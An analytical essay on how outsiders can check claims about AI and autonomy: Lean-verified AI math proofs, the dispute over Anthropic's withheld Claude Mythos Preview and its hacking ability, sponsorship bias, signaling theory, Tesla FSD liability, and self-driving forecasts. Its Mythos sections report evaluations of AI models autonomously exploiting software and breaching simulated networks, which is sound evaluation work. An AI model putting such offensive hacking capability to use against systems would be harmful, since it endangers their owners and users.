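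OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, released on October 26, illustrates two other limits of verification. It establishes that the pure quantum version of the theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Even after Lean has accepted such a proof, experts have to judge whether a long formal definition captures what physicists mean by the theory. The theorem is also only half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, so the headline "AI solves Yang–Mills" would be false.

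The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Lean can't detect this because its kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. The model did finish something that people had not, but the finding weakens the evidence that it could have devised the approach on its own. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) describes a similar complaint from August, when two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in OpenAI's Lean-checked proofs.

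### What a verified result leaves open

A proof is valid however many other problems the model failed to solve, but if a developer discloses only the successes, it is much harder to estimate how the model will do on the next problem. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, "at the per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". Someone had already written those 353 problems in formal language, so they may not be typical. The cost is also ambiguous. If it was $300 for each problem tried, each solution cost nearly $12,000, compared with $300 if the figure covers only the problems solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark built on the same catalog, which should make the number of problems tried public.

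OpenAI put the cost of its ten August results at $2,000 in total. For its Navier–Stokes proof in September, executives spoke of "millions of dollars" and roughly 10,000 agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A customer with an ordinary subscription shouldn't expect results like the Navier–Stokes proof.

Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for how much humans helped. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents translated a proof of the theorem into Lean in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens of output. The company says that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line goal. This claim is more credible than "largely autonomous" because it is precise, but outsiders can't check it.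 Testimony is stronger when it goes against the interests of the people giving it. Aaronson quotes three computer scientists who published a fast algorithm for a classic network problem in November and wrote that AI had generated its main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Academics build careers on having ideas, so they have little reason to give the credit away.

Success on checkable problems also doesn't automatically carry over to other work. Suppose 5% of a model's proofs are correct. If Lean rejects the bad ones, 100 independent attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one correct proof, and the user knows which it is. If the same model writes 100 business plans or legal strategies and 5% are good, the user has 95 bad ones and no automatic way to find them. Bloom already sees a mild version of this problem in mathematics, where amateurs post papers of 100 to 200 pages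 that an AI has written and checked and no human has read. The overstated reports in Epoch AI's research test are similar. A buyer who wants to use a model for work that has no such checker should give less weight to its theorems and ask how often its first answer is right.

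## A model the public could not use: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. The company described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could repair important software first, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Buyers who doubt a benchmark score can usually try the model themselves, and anyone can run a Lean proof through a checker. Outsiders could not check the claims about Mythos Preview in either way, so they had to argue from documents.

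### What Anthropic published

The most detailed evidence came from Anthropic's own security researchers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In an earlier experiment with the Firefox browser, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

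Outsiders could check very little of this. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. Anthropic hired these reviewers, but the figure is still a reason to think that most of the flaws were real. The post also gives the number of tries behind the OpenBSD discovery, which suggests that Anthropic was not only after a striking number. The successful run cost under $50, but Anthropic had made about a thousand runs for just under $20,000, and the researchers wrote that the smaller figure made sense only in hindsight.

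Anthropic also published hashes of its reports on some unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers, which meant by August 20 for flaws reported by April 7. Until a report was released, outsiders could tell from its hash only that Anthropic had written something and was willing to risk being proved wrong.

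### 72% and 4.4%

The system card, the long report that Anthropic publishes with a new model, contained a less flattering version of the Firefox result. Anthropic's testers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and ran five trials for each group, or 250 in all. The test used part of the browser without its usual layers of protection. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card's chapter on hacking, transcribes the charts:

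| Model and test | Full success | Partial control only |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, all crashes | 72.4% | 11.6% |
| Mythos Preview, without two bugs | 4.4% | 80.8% |
| Opus 4.6, all crashes | 0.8% | 14.4% |

The first row matches the researchers' post, since 181 successes in 250 trials is 72.4%. Anthropic's own text confirms what critics said about the second row. Almost every successful run relied on "the same two now-patched bugs", and the company reran the test without those bugs.

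Most of the 181 successes therefore used the same two bugs. Critics who quoted the 4.4% were right that the larger number is a poor measure of how many different flaws the model could exploit. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview exploited four, and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

But it doesn't matter that the two bugs had already been fixed, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed all the bugs in the test and the model was attacking the old version. The 4.4% figure is not the model's "real" success rate either. The model could choose which bug to work on and sensibly chose the easiest, so leaving out the easiest bugs lowers its score. Some of the remaining bugs may not allow a full takeover, in which case the best human expert would also have scored low. Neither percentage measures attacks on the browser people use, which has protections the test left out.

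### Small models and isolated code

By April 9, the security startup AISLE had published what became the skeptics' favorite evidence. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes isolating the relevant code for two of Anthropic's showcase flaws and showing it to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

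A reader then pointed out that one of these models also reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after it had been repaired. Fort tested this by running six models three times each on both versions, and he published the results. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code, so a report was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there. If one piece of code in a thousand had such a flaw, these models would produce about 670 false reports for each correct one.

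The experiment also did not test whether models could search for the flaws themselves. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), notes that the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw hinted at the kind of error to look for. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, reports a harder test in *Needles and haystacks*. Its researchers asked existing models, including Opus 4.6, to find vulnerabilities in the files containing the two flaws, and none succeeded. When the researchers narrowed the task to the right function, none succeeded reliably.

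Fort said plainly that his experiments did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaws on their own, but others were less careful. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* goes much further than the research behind it, and the article itself says Mythos might still be ahead at building exploits. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the security expert Bruce Schneier relied mainly on AISLE's research when he called Mythos marketing hype, and he apparently advises AISLE. AISLE sells a system that competes with what Anthropic was offering.

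AISLE's follow-up was better evidence. After Anthropic had finished scanning FreeBSD, AISLE ran its own system over the same code and found three more flaws. Nobody could have given the system hints, because the flaws were not yet known. This shows that Anthropic had missed some flaws and that others could also find new ones, though AISLE's system includes a good deal of its own engineering around the models.

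### The UK institute's tests

The first published test by a body with no commercial interest in the model came later in April from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

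Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The step averages and the failure of every other model make luck a less likely explanation, but the result supports "clearly better" more than it supports "in a different league".

The institute also acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders, and that the model started with access to it and was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The model failed a separate simulation of an industrial site. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

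In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had the newer, stronger version, so skeptics who had concluded that Anthropic was withholding something anyone could already buy were comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker one.

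### Warnings as advertising

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer software curl, expected a Mythos Preview scan to find a long list of problems, but it found one minor flaw. He called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", and many people agreed.

The argument is mostly about money. Anthropic was expected to go public, and a model that is too dangerous to release sounds like a very powerful one. A company that publishes the claims and keeps the model gets the publicity without the risk of disappointing customers. It may also be hiding that the model isn't ready. OpenAI had set a precedent in February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, before releasing it that November.

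Defenders replied that companies rarely win business customers by telling them a product could be extremely dangerous. They added that withholding the model was expensive, since Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months and a stronger model would presumably have sold very well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, took Anthropic's word because the biggest technology and security firms were cooperating, and a false claim would "quickly and obviously backfire".

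I would give these replies only moderate weight.

The abilities that make a hacking tool dangerous also help sell it, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A company gives up little by withholding a model it could not have served widely anyway. Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* defends most of Anthropic's case but concedes that partners may praise a product because a contract limits what they can say or because they want to keep their access. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend who thinks nobody can tell justified panic from advertising without government oversight.

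That may be true of Anthropic's motives. But a warning can be sincere, profitable and accurate all at once, and outsiders mainly needed to know whether it was accurate. Some observations could help with that:

| Observation | If the leap was real | If the warning was mostly advertising |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral tester compares the model with others | It does clearly better | It does about as well as the last one |
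| Anthropic reveals the hashed reports | Serious flaws, on time | Minor flaws or missed deadlines |
| Someone scans the same code with old and new models on the same budget | The new model finds many more flaws | It finds about as many |
| A similar model goes on sale | It has restrictions that inconvenience paying customers | It has few restrictions |

The absence of a known disaster, which skeptics also cited, could not show that the warning was empty. Safeguards might have worked, criminals might have been slow to act, or break-ins might have gone undetected.

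### June: a release and a review

The observation listed last in the table was the first to occur. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and some biology questions, while a less restricted configuration of the same model, Mythos 5, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

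Skeptics could say that the quick release suggests the danger was exaggerated. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. The developer Willison, who found the risks credible at the time, quoted that passage. The release fits both accounts fairly well. It weakens the argument from lost revenue, since the company gave up about two months of sales rather than a whole product.

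Two days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, treating the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The gap is clearer on ExploitBench, a newer benchmark of 41 browser flaws, where Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

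Epoch could not reach a firm conclusion about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Firefox's developers, for example, fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March, when they were using Opus 4.6. In April they fixed 423, and Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, but outsiders don't know how much more computing went into the April search.

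Anthropic's April post came close to providing the missing comparison. Its researchers had run each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. Mythos Preview took complete control of the program, the most severe level, ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic ran the test itself, and one run of Mythos Preview may have used more computing than one run of Opus 4.6. Still, the results agree with Epoch's in showing a moderate gain in finding flaws and a large gain in exploiting them. They also fit Anthropic's account in May, when *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named exploit development as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. The critics who concentrated on finding flaws were therefore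 addressing the weaker half of the claim.

### December: a harder network

By December the institute had built a much harder simulation called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

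Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

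These results come from newer models made by another company, so they can't show how good Mythos Preview was in April. They do show that the skill Anthropic warned about wasn't limited to one model and kept improving. In April the institute could confirm only attacks on weakly defended networks, but eight months later models were breaking into a hardened one.

### Who was right

Anthropic was right about exploits, and the institute's tests and Epoch's index both support its claim. The model also found a great many flaws, as Anthropic claimed, but the public evidence never established how much of that was due to the model and how much to the money spent. The critics were right about this, and right that 181 successes did not mean 181 flaws. They were wrong that cheap models could do the same work, at least on the evidence they cited, and the comparisons with GPT-5.5 misled them about the version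 that mattered.

Both sides' claims became stronger as other people repeated them. In April, Wiblin described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic had not said that, and Wiblin later wrote that he wished he had not said it. People likewise turned AISLE's narrow result about isolated code into the claim that small models had matched Mythos Preview.

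The institute's April evaluation was the most informative document when it appeared. It was short and rested on few attempts, but the testers had access that outsiders lacked, ran rival models on the same tasks and published a failure along with the successes. Epoch's review gives a fuller answer, but it came two months later, when a similar model was already on sale. Anthropic's system card was the second most informative, mainly because it included the Firefox test without the two bugs. Critics took their best number from that test, which Anthropic had published on the first day.

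## Incentives and what a company stakes on its claim

Anthropic stood to gain if people believed its warnings about Mythos Preview, and AISLE stood to gain if they didn't. A motive to exaggerate makes a statement weaker evidence, because the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose an engineer with nothing to sell would call a system reliable 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't, so her praise has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a sales director would praise the system 98% of the time when it is reliable and 80% of the time when it isn't, his praise has a ratio of about 1.2. His motive doesn't push the ratio below 1, so at worst his praise is no evidence either way, and "he would say that" is no reason to think the claim is false.

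### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how much a motive distorts evidence, because most reports of clinical trials state who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

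Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Their written conclusions were 1.34 times as likely to favor it (1.19 to 1.51), though the evidence for this figure is of lower quality. Sponsored trials assigned patients fairly and followed them up about as well as other trials did, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug), so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results, so readers should look at the results first.

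How much sponsorship weakens a single favorable result depends on where the extra favorable results come from. Suppose half of all tested drugs work, and independent trials come out favorable for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. A favorable independent result then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and 60% of independent trials are favorable. By the Cochrane figure, about 76% of sponsored trials would be. If the increase comes from bias that turns unfavorable results into favorable ones, a favorable sponsored result has a ratio of only about 1.6. If it comes from companies choosing better drugs to test, the ratio is still 3. Lundh and colleagues think there is a real bias that the standard checklists miss, but even then a favorable sponsored result is some evidence that the drug works.

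A later set of highly cited trials fits this pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of additives to infant formula and reports no significant link between funder and conclusion. In that sample, 32 of the 40 industry trials had positive conclusions, against 7 of the 11 that declared other funding. The ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly Cochrane's, but the sample was too small to establish it.

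AI companies probably have a bias in the same direction, but the estimate of its size doesn't carry over to them. Even in medicine, *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about industry funding of basic science than of clinical trials. Drug companies usually register a trial before it starts, and regulators examine the data before the drug goes on sale. AI companies rarely do anything similar with their internal tests, so their bias could easily be larger. On the other hand, a programmer can find out in an afternoon whether a new model is useful, while a doctor can't tell from her own patients whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

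### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a developer knows its system's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, and buyers think every value equally likely. Buyers want an accurate estimate, while the developer wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. Buyers can't trust exact figures, because if they did, the developer would have a reason to add 10 points.

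A developer that wants buyers to overestimate its product can still make an honest claim if the claim is vague. Suppose products score from 0 to 100, and each developer wants buyers' estimate to be 10 points too high. Developers say only "below 30" or "above 30", and buyers respond by estimating 15 or 65. A developer with a 25 wants buyers to think 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "below 30". One with a 35 wants them to think 45, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "above 30". If developers wanted estimates 25 or more points too high, no statement would convey anything. Most sellers want buyers to think as highly of the product as possible, so in this model their claims tell buyers nothing. Real companies also have reputations to lose and are subject to fraud laws.

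*Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) shows how an action can convey what talk can't. Suppose able workers are worth $100,000 to an employer and less able ones $50,000, and the employer can't tell them apart. A degree costs an able worker $30,000 in money and effort, and a less able one $60,000. If employers pay graduates $100,000 and everyone else $50,000, an able worker gains $20,000 by getting the degree and a less able one loses $10,000. Only the able workers get it, so the degree identifies them even if it taught them nothing. If it cost everyone $30,000, everyone would get one and it would reveal nothing.

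A signal is therefore informative to the extent that a dishonest company would lose more by sending it than an honest one would. A lavish launch event costs about the same whether the product works or not. The actions below are ordered roughly by how much a company would lose by taking them if its claim were false, from least to most.

| Action | What the company loses if the claim is false | What can reduce the loss |
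|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Some credibility | Vague wording or a distant date |
| Paid launch | Refunds, cancellations, bad reviews | Taking payment for features that don't exist yet |
| Securities filing | Fines and shareholder lawsuits | Legal protection for forecasts that come with warnings |
| Accepting liability for crashes | Compensation after every crash | Few cars and easy conditions |
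| Removing the safety driver | Crashes nobody aboard can prevent, then permits | A chase car, remote staff or one easy route |

The order can change with the details. Musk's 2016 tweet that a Tesla had driven with "no human input at all" had little consequence for him, but in 2018 he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over a tweet about taking the company private. A paid launch is very weak evidence if customers pay in advance. Tesla sold its FSD software that way for years and had the money whether or not the cars ever drove themselves. A subscription that customers can cancel is better evidence. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results, gives 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year. This suggests that many drivers find the supervised version worth paying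 for.

Companies tend to word official documents more carefully than posts, so a change of wording in one can be a warning. In its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla altered its statement that all its cars have self-driving hardware, according to Electrek (2026). About six months later, Musk said outright that cars with the HW3 computer could not drive unsupervised.

### Who pays for a crash

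Mercedes-Benz made the clearest promise about liability. In 2022 it began selling Drive Pilot in Germany, a Level 3 system that drives in slow motorway traffic while the person at the wheel does something else. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes while the system was driving. Volvo's chief executive had made the same promise for Volvo's self-driving cars in 2015, but Volvo had none on sale, so the promise exposed it to no liability at the time.

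Such a promise is stronger evidence when it covers more driving. Suppose 5,000 Mercedes cars each drive 500 miles a year on Drive Pilot. Even if the system crashed ten times as often as people do, the cars would have about 100 crashes a year. At $50,000 each, those would cost $5 million, which Mercedes can easily afford. Its promise is good evidence that the system works in traffic jams, but almost no evidence that it would work on city streets. Early in 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, reportedly because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build. Those reasons don't count against its safety.

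Tesla's customer documents leave responsibility with the driver. If each of the 1.74 million subscribers drove 5,000 miles a year on FSD and crashed as often as people do, accepting responsibility would cost Tesla about $1,000 per subscriber a year at $50,000 a crash, most of what a $99 monthly subscription brings in. With a tenth as many crashes, it would cost about $100. Tesla advertises that FSD has roughly one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers, so on its own figures it could cover each subscriber for a year for about one month's fee.

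Tesla has a good reason to keep drivers responsible while FSD is on, because otherwise they would probably stop watching the road, and the safety record it advertises comes from drivers who do watch. So its refusal to take responsibility isn't evidence that supervised FSD is dangerous, though it does suggest that Tesla isn't yet confident about customers' cars without supervision. The insurer Lemonade has staked some money on the supervised version, announcing in January 2026 that it would halve its per-mile rate for Tesla owners while FSD was driving.

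Contracts don't settle who pays when something goes wrong. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash with Autopilot engaged and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

When Tesla runs its own taxis without a person aboard, it has no driver to blame. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, told investors in October that the taxis' software would come to customers' cars, and mentioned the second quarter of 2027. When the software arrives, anyone can check whether the customer agreement still makes the owner responsible. If so, Tesla will be claiming less for the car than the word "unsupervised" suggests.

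Waymo has staked the most, because it has carried passengers for hundreds of millions of miles with no driver aboard. A company that knew its cars needed a driver would be very unlikely to do that, because serious crashes would soon follow. But taking this risk shows only what the company believes. Cruise also removed its safety drivers, and General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on it, yet its cars could not cope with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

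### Who gains from belief, and who from doubt

Musk's pay package gives him an unusually large personal interest in Tesla's claims. Shareholders approved it in November 2025, and it could be worth $1 trillion. According to Kothari, its targets include a million robotaxis in operation and ten million active FSD (Supervised) subscriptions. Tesla's market value must also pass a series of thresholds.

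By the end of 2026 Tesla had reached about 17% of the target of ten million subscriptions and, by a crowd-sourced count of 1,300, 0.13% of the target of one million robotaxis. At the past year's growth rate, it would meet the subscription target in about three and a half years, while the taxi fleet would have to become nearly 770 times as large to meet its target. Tesla can meet the subscription target even if no customer's car ever drives unsupervised.

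The package rewards Musk for delivering cars and subscriptions, but also for anything that raises Tesla's market value, including investors' belief in things it has not yet delivered. Outsiders can't tell from the package which of his statements are true, but they can tell which numbers deserve a close look. They should ask what Tesla counts as a robotaxi in operation, and whether it counts free trials or bundled subscriptions as active subscriptions.

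AI companies raising money also have a motive to exaggerate, because investors pay now for what a company's models may do years later. Customers can't catch an exaggeration about a model they can't use, so outsiders should discount claims about unreleased models more heavily.

People can also profit by casting doubt on a company's claims. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. In September 2020 the short seller Hindenburg Research reported that the truck maker Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill and presented it as a working vehicle. Hindenburg had a motive to invent this, but it also identified the road, so others could check the slope. Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power. It later agreed to pay $125 million to settle with the SEC, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud.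 President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

Short sellers lose money when they are wrong. By one estimate, those who bet against Tesla lost about $40 billion in 2020. Holding such a bet for years is expensive, so it is a strong sign of doubt, but a short seller who plans to buy the shares back within days can profit if a frightening report briefly lowers the price. Commentators risk much less. A writer whose subscribers pay for doubts about Tesla or chatbots may lose more readers by conceding a success than by missing one, and a writer with enthusiastic subscribers has the opposite incentive. Rivals such as AISLE, or Waymo when it criticizes driver-assistance systems, gain customers if people doubt the competition.

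Dismissing these critics for their motives while accepting a company's statements about itself would be inconsistent. Hindenburg's report deserved attention because it gave a location that others could check, just as a program can check a proof. Musk's admission that HW3 wasn't good enough needs little skepticism because it went against his interests.

### What false claims have cost

Penalties make false claims riskier, but so far they have been small or slow to arrive. In March 2024 the SEC brought its first cases over "AI washing", which means exaggerating a company's use of AI. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in AI models to choose investments, but it had no such ability. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying that its drive-through system eliminated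 the need for people to take orders, when most orders needed human help. The SEC ordered Presto to stop but didn't fine it.

In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines completed them by hand, and the real automation rate was effectively zero.

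All these cases were about what a system could do at the time, because a false statement about the present is much easier to prove than a dishonest forecast. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust "our system takes orders without staff" than "our system will take orders without staff". The cases also suggest asking about human help first, since Presto and Nate both used hidden workers.

In July 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". It upheld the accusation in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars would take effect. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the license.

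Customers have not yet done much better in court. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on October 16 an appeals court threw out an order letting thousands of California buyers sue together over Tesla's hardware claim. The judges said the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the claim. They did not rule on whether it was false, and the case continues. In Austria, two law firms are preparing a suit on behalf of hundreds of owners, according to trend's *Tesla droht Klage in Österreich* (2026). WinFuture reports that about 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a Dutch initiative seeking refunds and compensation for their cars' lost value.

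Tesla could still end up paying a lot. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 owners of HW3 cars bought FSD. Refunding all of them at the top price of $15,000 would cost $4.5 billion, though most paid less. But a company considering such a claim in 2016 could have expected years of sales before any court made it pay.

### Questions a company doesn't answer

Before each earnings call, Tesla's shareholders submit questions online and vote on them with their shares. For the call on October 21, 2026, the fifth-ranked question was when HW3 owners would learn whether they could get a free upgrade. Lambert reports that it had 557 votes, representing 652,900 shares. Tesla's head of investor relations read out nine questions but not this one. At least two of the nine ranked below it, and another was not in the top ten. No analyst asked about HW3 either.

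This silence was more informative than most, because Tesla knew about the question and "yes, free of charge" would have pleased a lot of customers. Suppose a company with a free upgrade ready would skip such a question 10% of the time, and a company without one 50% of the time. The odds that Tesla had no free upgrade ready are then five times what they were before the call.

This inference is weaker because a company facing lawsuits may avoid a subject on its lawyers' advice, whatever its plans are. The appeals court had ruled five days earlier. If the two probabilities were 40% and 70%, their ratio would be only 1.75.

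Six weeks later, at the shareholder meeting where Musk admitted the chip's fault, a car owner did get to ask him about HW3, according to IT之家. WinFuture reports that Musk offered FSD buyers a free transfer of the package to a new Tesla and a discount on the car, but gave no amount or date. He announced no replacement computer for the old cars. So the most likely explanation for the silence in October was correct, and Tesla had no free upgrade to announce.

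Musk's silence about when Tesla discovered the fault is only weak evidence that Tesla knew early. If Tesla learned of it only recently, saying so would help the company, because the worst possibility for Tesla is that it knew while still putting the chip into new cars. But his lawyers would probably have told him not to discuss dates in either case.

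## Predictions about self-driving cars and robots: who was right

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, consider third parties' assessments of them (including degrees and other credentials), look for interests and biases, and check their past records.

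In 2017 the first four kinds of evidence would not have helped a city official who wanted to know whether driverless cars were about to arrive. Technical arguments about rare traffic situations were hard for an official to judge. The executives promising driverless cars had large budgets and good engineers. They also had cars and shares to sell, but some skeptics had robots to sell. The executives far outnumbered the skeptics, but Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that a second expert adds no evidence if he would repeat the first one's opinion whether or not it was true. Suppose one executive's forecast is twice as probable if driverless cars are near as if they aren't. Twenty independent forecasts like that have a combined likelihood ratio of about a million (2²⁰). If the other nineteen executives would have repeated the first one's forecast either way, the ratio is still 2.

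Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can't check answers to questions they can't answer themselves, but he points out that some questions become easy with time. Few people can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who keeps getting such dates right must know something about eclipses. Goldman admits that novices only occasionally have a record like this for the experts they are judging. They do for self-driving cars, because several people made written predictions with dates. But a driverless taxi is harder to recognize than an eclipse, since a passenger looking at an empty driver's seat can't tell whether someone is assisting the car remotely.

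### What the carmakers expected

In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks collected forecasts of when driverless cars would arrive, made by executives of carmakers, parts suppliers and ride-hailing companies. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, reports that 17 of the 23 forecasts were due by the end of 2021 and that none of those had come true. Audi had forecast full autonomy for 2017 and Jaguar Land Rover for 2024, and both missed their dates. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that the list now has 20 forecasts and that all 18 due by 2025 failed.

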